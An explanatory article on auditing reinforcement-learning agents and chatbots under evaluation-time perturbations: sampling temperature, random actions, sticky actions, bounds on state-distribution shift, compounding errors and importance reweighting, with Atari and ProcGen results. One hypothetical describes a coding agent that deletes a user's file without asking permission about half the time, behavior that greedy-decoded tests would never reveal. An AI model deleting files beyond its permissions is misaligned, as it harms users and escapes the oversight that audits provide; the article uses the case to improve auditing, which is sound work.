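# Does interpreting a policy under evaluation-time perturbations reveal its deployed behavior?

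## Policies, rollouts and the reasons evaluators add noise

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. Researchers now use the word for chatbots, game players and robot controllers. The *deployed policy* is the policy as users meet it, including its sampling settings, its tools and the software around it. To learn how it behaves, auditors often test it with something changed. They mix in random actions, use a different sampling setting, or add noise to the network's weights. Any such difference between the tested and deployed policies is a *perturbation*. Perturbations can produce situations that ordinary runs seldom contain and reveal when a system succeeds only by rote, but they also mean that the auditor is observing a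 policy that differs from the deployed one.

### A robot on a grid, and a chatbot

A robot on a grid of two rows and three columns starts in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one. It can step up, down, left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The *state* is what the policy bases its action on, here the robot's cell. Suppose the policy picks "right" in the bottom row and, because of an unnoticed flaw, "left" everywhere in the top row. A *rollout* is one run from a start state to an end, with all states and actions recorded. The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs in a policy's rollouts. Every rollout of this policy has one decision in the start cell, one in the bottom-middle cell and none in the top row.

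Suppose an auditor replaces the robot's step, one time in five, with a step in a random direction. Each decision in the bottom row then has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a step up, and about 11% of rollouts enter the top row before they reach the goal. There, the robot heads for the top-left corner and pushes against the wall until another random step frees it. The auditor has found a real flaw, but this behavior never occurs in deployment as long as the robot starts in its usual cell and nothing knocks it off course.

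The same terms apply to language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the state as the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the action as the next token, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000. The policy is the set of next-token probabilities that the model already computes. Each action adds a token to the text, and in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) the rollout ends when the policy produces a special end token.

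For the state distribution, *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the formula

d(s) = Σₜ P(sₜ = s | π),

which adds up, over all steps t, the probability that the policy π is in state s at that step. The first state comes from the distribution of prompts. A chatbot's state distribution therefore depends on its users as well as on its weights. Text only grows, too, so a rollout never returns to an earlier state. The robot can step back down into the bottom row, but a chatbot that has produced one odd word carries that word in its state for the rest of the reply.

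### From scores to actions

A network typically scores each action, and a separate rule uses the scores to choose one. Under the *greedy* rule, the agent always takes the highest-scoring action. Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, it takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the highest-scoring action otherwise. With n actions, the highest-scoring one therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/n, and each of the others has probability ε/n.

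*Softmax sampling* draws an action at random with probabilities that follow the scores. If z(a) is the score of action a, then

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is the *temperature*. Take three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the top action rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%; at T = 2 the three stand at 51%, 31% and 19%. As T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy. Epsilon-greedy noise treats the second-best action and the worst one alike, whereas softmax sampling keeps their order at any temperature, and so the two kinds of randomness lead a policy into different states.

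Evaluators of game agents also add randomness from outside the policy. With *sticky actions*, at each step there is a probability ς that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. At ς = 0.25, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time. If the agent keeps sending that action, the probability of a delay of exactly k steps is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. With *no-op starts*, each game begins with a random number of "do nothing" actions, and the agent then plays without interference. Another kind of *random start* places the agent in a position from the middle of a human's game.

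### Games an agent can learn by heart

The habit of adding noise comes largely from Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a research platform that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console, was originally deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same outcome, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

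*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm built to do this, called the Brute. It stores a tree of every history it has played, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. In an early report from 2015, it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

In a short workshop study, *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) ran two finished agents on 61 games. One had evolved on deterministic games and was known to memorize. The other had evolved with a random action mixed in at a rate of one in 200. They considered noise ideal if it ruined the memorizer's performance without harming the other agent's. No-op starts of up to 499 steps changed the memorizer's score in every game but Pitfall, where it scored zero either way, but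 they also badly hurt the noise-trained agent. Random actions ruined the memorizer's performance even at the one-in-200 rate. Randomly repeating the previous action did the same damage to the memorizer and had very little effect on the other agent.

Machado and colleagues built those repeats into the ALE as sticky actions, with ς = 0.25. According to the platform's current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human testers could not detect lag. The table gives average scores from Machado and colleagues for the Brute and for DQN, a deep-learning agent, with and without sticky actions.

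| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute led in only two of these five games even without noise, so its early record partly reflected how the 2015 report scored agents. Its performance still clearly collapsed under sticky actions. But the agents in the sticky columns also learned with sticky actions, so the table compares learning methods in two versions of a game. For an agent trained with sticky actions, removing them would be the perturbation. The workshop study is closer to an auditor's situation because it added noise to agents that had finished learning.

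Current practice varies. On Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the recommended version 5 of each game repeats actions 25% of the time, while the older version that the page describes as the most popular has no repeats. Among papers from 2026, *OPTS-TTPO* uses sticky actions on 57 games, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* combines a 25% repeat rate with up to 30 no-ops at the start. *ANO*, which describes its preprocessing as standard, and *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* also use up to 30 no-ops. Scores for the same game in different papers may therefore reflect different noise settings. These settings do not always change which agent scores higher. In *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework that switched sticky actions on by default, they usually lowered scores but left the stronger of two agents ahead. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*,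 by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), found that such noise does not always detect memorization.

### Perturbed relative to what?

No rule for choosing actions is neutral. DQN learns a value for each action, and its natural policy is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest value. If it is deployed that way, a test with 5% random actions is a perturbed test. Other agents learn a probability for each action and sample from those probabilities throughout training, so their greedy version is derived from the policy they trained with.

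Greedy and sampled play can produce very different scores. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained networks both ways on the same unseen levels of ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. In the game Miner, sampled play averaged 5.93, uniformly random play 1.17, and greedy play 0.60, which is worse than chance. In Fruitbot, greedy play scored higher than sampled play, 25.79 to 22.89, so no single correction converts one rule's results into the other's. Keshari trained on a small computing budget, which tends to leave a policy undecided between actions, and the gap shrinks when one action dominates. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) reports similar results from greedy and sampled choice for a factory-scheduling agent, partly because one action dominates. Evaluators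 do not always choose the rule deliberately. Keshari also read the code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects and found that nine sampled test-time actions without any explicit setting where the evaluation ran.

Chatbots usually sample their outputs, and some vendors no longer let customers change the sampling settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Testing such a model with greedy decoding is therefore a perturbation, and it could produce loops that users seldom see.

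Several later models no longer let users change the temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* both state that the service ignores custom temperatures. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* includes a notice from Anthropic that any non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 5 produces an error. An error alerts the auditor, but if the service silently ignores the setting, an auditor can request temperature zero, receive ordinary samples and report them as greedy output.

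Sampling settings can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record a change in the default "top_p" from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. This setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach the given total, so the new default excluded more of the unlikely ones. The change gave anyone who relied on the default a new deployed policy, and an auditor looking for rare outputs would have had reason to test again.

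### Kinds of perturbation and kinds of claim

Evaluators can perturb a policy once or throughout a rollout. A no-op start is a *one-off perturbation* because it puts the agent in an unfamiliar position and then lets the deployed policy make every choice. Epsilon-greedy noise that runs through the whole game is a *persistent perturbation*. Machado and colleagues make a similar distinction between methods that vary the start and methods that interfere throughout. They give Q*bert as a game where persistent interference can do real harm, because a single random move may send the player off the edge of a pyramid. An auditor can perturb a chatbot once by writing the first sentence of its reply and letting the model continue at its normal settings, or persistently by raising the temperature for the whole reply.

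An auditor can also draw two kinds of conclusion from a rollout. One is a *conditional claim*, which is about what the policy does if it is in a given state. For example, the Atari game Breakout stays frozen until the player presses the fire button. Suppose an agent ranks some other button highest on the frozen screen. "On this screen, the agent's first choice is not to fire" is a conditional claim, and an auditor can check it by giving the network that screen and reading off the scores, however the screen came about. Under epsilon-greedy noise with ε = 0.05 and four possible actions, a random press starts the game after about 80 decisions on average, and the agent may then get a respectable score. Deployed greedily, the agent never starts the game. The noise therefore hides a flaw that affects every deployed game, whereas in the grid example it revealed a flaw that deployment never reaches.

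A *frequency claim* is about how often a behavior occurs in deployment. Heist, another ProcGen game, gives 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so Keshari's average scores can be converted to completion rates. The agent finished about 29% of unseen levels with sampling and about 5% with greedy choice. The claim that it finishes three levels in ten is therefore roughly true if the network is deployed with sampling, but badly wrong if the same network is deployed with greedy choice.

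A frequency claim does not transfer directly from perturbed rollouts to deployment, because the perturbed rollouts average over different states and often over different choices as well. A conditional claim about the policy's next action in a given state is more likely to transfer. It holds if the auditor left the network's weights alone, read the choice under the deployed action rule, and counted as part of the state everything the policy acts on. The last condition is easy to miss. A single Atari image does not show which way the ball is moving, so many agents receive several recent frames at once, and a random move can still be visible in those frames after the game looks normal again. Noise in the weights violates the first condition, since the altered network is a different policy even in an ordinary state. A conditional claim can also be true but matter very little, as with the robot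 in its corner. How much it matters depends on how often deployment reaches the state, and the auditor cannot determine that from the perturbed rollouts alone.

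## Calculating how far a perturbation moves the visited states

How far a perturbation shifts the state distribution depends on how often the tested policy acts differently from the deployed one and how long the effects of those different actions last. An auditor can usually calculate the frequency from the noise settings. How long the effects last depends on the game or conversation, and general formulas that ignore this give answers too loose to use.

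### One different action in twenty

Take a deterministic game with 18 possible actions and a greedy deployed policy. An auditor tests it with epsilon-greedy noise at ε = 0.05. One random draw in 18 happens to pick the greedy action anyway, so the chance of a different action at each step is

p = 0.05 × 17/18 ≈ 0.047.

The chance that a noisy rollout takes only greedy actions in its first t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ. About half of the noisy rollouts still follow the greedy path after 14 steps, and about 0.8% do after 100. In a game of several hundred steps, the auditor will practically never see a complete rollout that deployment could have produced.

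This figure counts whole rollouts, however, and a rollout that has left the greedy path may soon come back to it. Suppose the greedy agent always stays in one main room. Any different action takes it through a door into a side room, where it spends 20 steps before it returns, whatever it does there. The agent spends on average 1/p ≈ 21.2 steps in the main room between departures, so the long-run share of states in the side room is 20/(21.2 + 20), or about 49%. For a recovery time of L steps the formula is

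share of new states = pL / (1 + pL).

| Steps to recover | Share of observed states that the greedy policy never visits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 83% |

Every row uses the same noise. With one-step recovery, more than 99% of 100-step rollouts contain a deviation, but over 95% of the states in them are ones the policy ordinarily visits when deployed.

These are long-run shares. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) proved that such shares exist for any policy in a game that restarts whenever it ends, as long as games have a finite average length. The shares in a short game can differ a little. If the agent starts in the main room and plays for only 100 steps, the side room accounts for about 46% of the states instead of 49%.

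If the agent never recovers, every state after the first deviation is new, which amounts to 79% of the states in a 100-step game. A language model never recovers if its state is defined as the exact text.

### A general bound, and why it fails here

Reinforcement-learning theory has a bound on this shift that needs no knowledge of rooms or doors. It uses a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The discounted state distribution is

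d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

An auditor would get this distribution by stopping each rollout with probability 1 − γ at every state and recording the state where it stopped. At γ = 0.99, the average rollout would contain 100 states.

The bound also depends on how much two policies differ in a given state. The *total-variation distance* measures this as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For the greedy policy and its noisy version, it equals p in every state, because the noise moves 0.047 of probability from the greedy action to the other 17 actions.

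Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that

Σₛ |d′(s) − d(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × (average total-variation distance between the policies),

where d and d′ are the state distributions of the two policies and the average runs over the states that the first policy visits. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.047, the right-hand side is 198 × 0.047, or about 9.4. But the left-hand side can never exceed 2, the value for two policies that have no state in common. The bound is therefore vacuous. It would fall below 2 only if the auditor cut ε to about 0.01, or set γ below about 0.955, which corresponds to rollouts of some 22 steps.

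A policy difference of p at one step changes the distribution of the next state by at most 2p. The bound is so loose because its proof allows that change to persist in full at every later step, with weights that add up to 1/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore the same 9.4 however quickly the agent recovers. Measured only by which room the agent is in, the actual distance at γ = 0.99 is 0.09 with one-step recovery, 0.92 with 20-step recovery, and 1.65 if the agent never returns.

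Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, replaced the factor 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient that reflects how quickly the influence of past states fades. For the one-step game their bound gives 0.09, which is exactly right. Calculating the coefficient requires the transition probabilities between all the states. An auditor rarely has those for a real game and never has them for a chatbot with live users, so in practice the auditor has to measure the shift.

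### When errors compound

Imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, has a closely related problem. The learner trains on the states the expert visited but then acts in the states its own actions lead to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. A learner that errs with probability e on the expert's states may make as many as T²e mistakes in T steps, rather than the Te one might expect. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that this quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

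*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of how mistakes accumulate. If a learner has probability e of making its first error at each step, that error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. A learner that can't recover also gets every later step wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes in a run of T steps. With e = 0.001, the expected total is about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If the learner recovered at once, the expected totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

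A noisy test policy is in effect an imperfect copy of the deployed policy, with a known error rate of 0.047. The quadratic formula gives an upper bound of 472 wrong steps out of 100, so it is no more help than the previous bound. A second theorem from Ross and colleagues gives a more useful bound. The total extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits and u is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An auditor who adds random actions knows e because the noise is the same in every state.

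In the side-room game, if each step in the side room counts as 1, one wrong action adds 20. The theorem therefore allows at most 94 side-room steps in a 100-step game, and the actual average is 46. With one-step recovery, the limit is 4.7 and the actual average is 4.5. An auditor can also estimate u by forcing a single different action, letting the deployed policy continue undisturbed, and counting the steps until the rollout looks normal again. This is only an estimate because the auditor may not have tried the worst action.

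Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe how recovery can fail. A self-driving car learns from human drivers, and its input includes its own previous action. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the car learns to brake whenever it has just braked. One mistaken touch of the brake can keep it braking. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. With enough data and a network that can represent the expert exactly, the error goes to zero. If some error is unavoidable but the expert visits all the learner's states reasonably often, the total cost grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the learner enters states that the expert never visits, quadratic growth is unavoidable without more help from the expert.

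The quadratic result is thus a worst case, and experiments often give better results. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trained imitators for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, and varied the length of the task. After they put rewards on a common scale, longer tasks did not widen the gap between imitator and expert, and in Beam Rider the gap shrank slightly.

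Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially rather than quadratically with the number of steps when actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's motor forces. This can happen even in a physical system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their simulation, random inputs caused larger errors at first than an imitator did, but only the imitator's errors built up. An imitator's errors depend on the state, so they can push the system the same way again and again, whereas independent random pushes tend to cancel out. Noise in a network's weights also causes errors that depend on the state, because the altered network makes the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state. A test with random actions may therefore be a poor guide to how far weight noise would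 shift the states the same robot visits.

### Can a language model recover?

A chatbot's text never returns to its earlier state, but there is mixed evidence on whether its behavior returns to normal. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) had the small language model GPT-2 continue 50-token extracts from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens. They scored it against a version trained further on Wikipedia text. Errors accumulated almost quadratically with length. Accumulation added 61% to the expected error under greedy decoding, compared with 39% when sampling at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 1.2, so greedy decoding moved this model furthest from ordinary text.

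*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports the opposite tendency. Language models given shuffled or random text to continue still produced passages of reasonable quality. If errors had compounded, those passages should have been badly distorted. The judgment of quality was informal, but the result shows that a damaged start does not always ruin the text that follows.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment. Models had to look up numbers in a small dictionary and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier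 answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to simply continue the pattern in the text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history had helped.

The same perturbation can therefore disrupt one model's later behavior and leave another's unchanged. The worst case still influences how developers train agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) starts from the quadratic result and has a teacher model supply the right action in states the student itself has reached.

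### Temperature over 200 choices

Temperature changes every choice a little, so its effects also build up over a rollout. Suppose a model has two options at each step, and the score (or *logit*) of the second is 4 below that of the first. At temperature T, softmax gives the second option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(4/T)). The table extends this calculation to 200 choices, assuming the scores are the same each time.

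| Temperature | Probability per choice | Expected number in 200 choices | Rollouts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.07 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | 24 | almost 100% |

If the model is deployed at T = 1, nearly every reply contains the second option at least once. In a test at T = 0.5, more than nine in ten replies don't contain it. In a test at T = 2, every reply contains it, but about 24 times, which practically never happens in deployment. The greedy reply is also unusual, since only 2.7% of replies at T = 1 match it from start to finish.

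High temperatures are more disruptive with a real vocabulary than a two-option example suggests. Suppose one token leads and 30,000 others each score 15 lower. The 30,000 together have a probability of about 0.9% at T = 1 and 94% at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens is the same, but the model now picks one of the 30,000 at almost every step. A top-p cutoff may remove some of this tail, so the auditor needs to know all the sampling settings and the order in which the software applies them.

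Greedy decoding has a different problem when two options are almost equally likely. Suppose a coding agent reaches a point where it has a 51% chance of asking for permission to delete a file and a 49% chance of deleting it straight away. Under sampling, about half of the users who reach that point lose the file without warning. Under greedy decoding the agent always asks, so even ten thousand tests would never show it deleting the file without permission.

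Near-ties also make the greedy result sensitive to small numerical changes. The gap between 51% and 49% corresponds to a score difference of only 0.04. Rounding error can be larger than that, because the 16-bit number format bfloat16 represents values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. A change of hardware or software that shifts the scores slightly could therefore switch the greedy agent from always asking to always deleting. Under sampling, swapping the two scores would only raise the deletion rate from 49% to 51%. Sampling matches the greedy sequence less often as near-ties accumulate. With ten independent 51/49 choices, it produces that sequence about once in 840 rollouts.

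### Reweighting noisy rollouts

An auditor who already has a large set of noisy rollouts may hope to correct for the noise afterwards. The standard method gives each rollout an *importance weight*, which is the probability of its actions under the deployed policy divided by their probability under the tested one:

w = Πₜ π_deployed(aₜ | sₜ) / π_tested(aₜ | sₜ).

Each rollout is weighted by its probability under the deployed policy divided by its probability under the tested policy. The game's randomness is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of this ratio. Rollouts that are more likely in deployment than in testing get more weight, and the weighted fraction of rollouts that show a behavior estimates how often it occurs in deployment. Methods for estimating rare events deliberately test a policy that makes the event more common, then use the same weights to correct the estimate.

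The correction works only if enough rollouts receive a substantial weight. The *effective sample size* measures this:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

It equals the number of rollouts if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single rollout has all the weight.

In the 18-action game, a rollout with even one non-greedy action has weight zero, because the greedy policy would never produce it. A 100-step rollout with only greedy actions has a weight of about 126. About 79 of 10,000 noisy rollouts of this length have nonzero weight, so the effective sample size is about 79. This overstates how much the auditor learns, because the game is deterministic and the 79 rollouts are identical. A single run without noise would have given the same information. At 200 steps, the expected number of usable rollouts falls below one. Early behavior is easier to recover, because about 6,200 of the 10,000 rollouts still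 follow the greedy path after ten steps.

Reweighting rollouts to the deployed temperature works better when the temperature change is small. The earlier example was a model with 200 two-way choices and a score gap of 4, deployed at T = 1. For that model, 10,000 rollouts sampled at T = 1.1 have an effective sample size of about 6,200. If they are sampled at T = 2, a few rollouts dominate the estimate.

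Reweighting the test rollouts can recover deployed behavior only if the tested policy gives some probability to everything the deployed policy might do. If the deployed policy samples but the auditor decoded greedily, no reweighting of the greedy rollouts will reveal file deletions that happen only under sampling.

### Measuring the shift directly

Because the general bound is too loose and weights often collapse, it is more practical to collect some deployed rollouts and compare them with the perturbed ones. Two sets of rollouts from the same deployed policy will also differ somewhat by chance, so an auditor should first split the deployed rollouts in two and measure the distance between the halves as a baseline for all the comparisons.

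The simplest measure is *state overlap*. To calculate it, the auditor takes the smaller of each state's two frequencies, in deployed and in perturbed rollouts, and adds these up across all states. The overlap is 100% if the distributions are identical and 0% if they share no states. In the side-room game with 20-step recovery, it is 51% when the auditor counts rooms.

Overlap is easy to calculate for a small game, but the result depends on what counts as the same state. Two long chatbot conversations almost never match word for word, even under identical settings, so exact overlap would be near zero for any test. An auditor can group states by features such as the room, the number of lives left or the last tool called, but the calculation then misses differences within a group. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) counts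 a state as on-policy if the agent reaches it with a probability above some small threshold, but a sample can miss rare states. A state that occurs in one deployed rollout in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and if it then appeared in the perturbed rollouts, it would look like a product of the noise.

A second measure compares *internal representations*, the activations inside the network as it processes each state. Witty and colleagues studied a network that played the Atari game Amidar, and measured how far its last-layer activations in altered game states were from those in its training states. The agent did worst in the states that were furthest away. An audit would naturally use the deployed rollouts as the reference, finding the nearest deployed state to each perturbed one and checking whether the distance exceeds the usual distance between the two halves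 of the deployed rollouts.

Measuring distances between the network's activations works even when states never repeat exactly, but it misses differences between states that don't affect those activations. This can mislead an auditor, because a network may fail by treating two different situations as the same, a possibility that Witty and colleagues also raise. Distances in one layer may also miss a difference that is clear in another.

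The third method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If both sets are equally large, the best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is the total-variation distance between them. Given single states from the side-room game, a classifier can reach at most about 74% with 20-step recovery and 52% with one-step recovery. Given whole 100-step rollouts, it can reach 99.6%, since almost every noisy rollout contains a deviation. The auditor should therefore use single states if the audit's claim is about states, and whole rollouts if it is about rollouts.

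High accuracy on new examples is good evidence of a shift, and the formula turns it into a minimum size for D. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that there is no shift, because a better classifier might have found a difference. States from the same rollout should not be split between the training and test sets, or the classifier may succeed by recognizing individual rollouts. The auditor should also find out what the classifier relies on, which may be something as trivial as a timestamp or the length of the reply. The same method can compare simulated tool calls with real ones.

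## Testing game-playing agents with random actions

Randomness in a trained agent's choice of actions can raise its score, lower it, or barely change it. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, found all three outcomes among agents trained in the same way. They trained 40 agents, five on each of eight Atari games, with PPO, a standard learning method in which agents sample their actions during training. Each trained agent played 100 games under each of eleven rules for choosing actions. The rules were greedy choice, softmax sampling at five temperatures, a much flatter way of turning action scores into probabilities, and four variants that excluded the one or two lowest-scoring actions. The table gives average game scores under five of the rules.

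| Game | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 733 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 90.8 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 | 96 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 407 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 8,113 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
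| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 |

In Breakout, sampling at T = 0.5 raised the average score by 57%. Scores formed a low cluster and a high one, and games sampled at T = 1 landed in the low cluster less often than greedy games did. In Qbert, sampling at T = 1 lowered the agents' score by 38% from its greedy level. Pong scores barely changed until T = 2.

The agent's score in Kung-Fu Master rose 37% at T = 0.1 and fell 40% at T = 1. A temperature of 0.1 changes very few choices. If the second-best action scores 0.5 below the best, the agent picks it less than 1% of the time, but if the gap is only 0.1, it picks it about 27% of the time. The greedy score in this game therefore seems to depend heavily on which action the agent picks when the top actions score almost the same.

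### Which column is the deployed agent?

These agents sampled actions at T = 1 during training, so the T = 1 column measures the policy that training produced. But *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as common to train a softmax policy and then evaluate or deploy its greedy version. For an agent deployed that way, sampling at T = 1 is the perturbation. An auditor who tested a greedily deployed Qbert agent at T = 1 would report 2,405 points, when the agent scores 3,894 in use. In Breakout, the same mistake would overstate the agent's score by a third.

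Jang and colleagues recommend that developers tune the amount of randomness. This is sensible advice for someone who can still choose how the agent will act, but an auditor has to use whatever setting the developer chose.

A policy's behavior can also change while its score stays the same. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. At T = 1 the Pong agents' average entropy was 1.13 nats, about the same as an even choice among three of the game's six actions. The sampled Pong agent must therefore often take a different action from the greedy one, yet it still wins nearly every point. Some of these differences may not affect the game, since Keshari found in ProcGen that 32% to 66% of a policy's entropy lay on actions with identical effects. In Freeway the entropy at T = 1 was only 0.04, so the sampled agent nearly always took the greedy action,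 leaving few changes that could affect the score. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to count the changed actions as well as compare the scores.

Keshari's ProcGen results are just as mixed. Sampling did better in three of the eight games, greedy choice did better in two, and the results in the other three were too close to tell which was better.

Even a few random actions can greatly lower the scores of agents that learn a value for each action. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) gives scores for such agents in the Atari shooting game Phoenix. One version scored 330,000 without random actions, 194,000 with 1% and 94,000 with 3%. Another version scored higher than the first without random actions (406,000) but lower with 1% (171,000).

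A fall this steep doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness in the policy. Suppose a game lasts 10,000 decisions and one random action in a hundred is immediately fatal. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving to the end with 1% random actions, and about a 5% chance with 3%. These figures would hold even for a perfect player, because the damage comes from actions the player did not choose.

### Why randomness might help or hurt

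Jang and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a little randomness can help. Two different situations may look identical on the screen, in which case a fixed response will be wrong in one of them. A greedy agent may also fall into a repetitive loop that a random action would break.

Keshari tested a rival explanation, that the greedy rule can pick the wrong move when a policy splits its preference among equivalent actions. Suppose a policy gives 20% to each of three actions that move left and 25% to one that moves right. It moves left 60% of the time when sampled, but the greedy rule picks right. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before making the greedy choice. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores in both games stayed below those of random play. Split preferences are therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Loops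 remain a plausible cause, though Keshari did not isolate them. An auditor can look for loops by searching the greedy rollouts for stretches that repeat.

To explain why more randomness usually hurts, Jang and colleagues turned to the agents' value estimates. A PPO agent has a policy network, which picks actions, and a value network, which predicts the reward still to come. After each step they calculated the *temporal-difference error*,

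δ = r + 0.99 × V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V(s) the predicted value before the action and V(s′) the predicted value after it. A negative δ means that the step went worse than predicted. They averaged δ over unlikely actions, which they defined as those with less than half, or less than a tenth, of the probability that an even choice would give. At T = 2 in Kung-Fu Master, the average for the least likely group was −10.7. They concluded that the value network is overoptimistic about situations it seldom saw in training, and that this causes the lower scores.

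Their data do not establish that conclusion, because the value network takes no part in choosing a finished PPO agent's actions. Replacing it with a perfect one, without changing the policy network, would leave every score in the table the same. Poor value estimates may have harmed the policy during training, but they cannot explain why the same finished policy scores lower at a higher temperature.

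An accurate value network would also produce negative errors after unlikely actions, because a trained policy makes actions unlikely largely when they tend to turn out badly. Suppose that in some state a policy has a 95% chance of taking a good action worth 10 points and a 5% chance of taking a bad one worth nothing. The correct value of that state, ignoring the discount, is 9.5. When the agent takes the bad action, the error is −9.5, even though the prediction was correct.

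Some of the errors have the wrong sign. In Qbert, using the looser definition of an unlikely action, the average error was +2.5 at T = 0.1 and +1.7 at T = 0.5, where the score was already 12% below the greedy score. The simpler explanation is that higher temperatures make the agent take more bad actions, which requires no error in the value network. The scores are valid whichever explanation is right.

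### Maze agents that memorized ten levels

Researchers also use noise to expose memorization, and Zhang and colleagues tested in 2018 whether this works for neural networks. Their agents moved through small mazes that contained two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a final object worth 0.1 that ended the level, so the best possible total was 2.1. An agent lost a point if it did not finish within 200 steps.

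The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and set other levels aside for testing. In the simplest mazes, the best agents in every group scored 2.1 on their training levels. On new levels, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Agents with a different network design scored −0.6 on new levels after training on 10.

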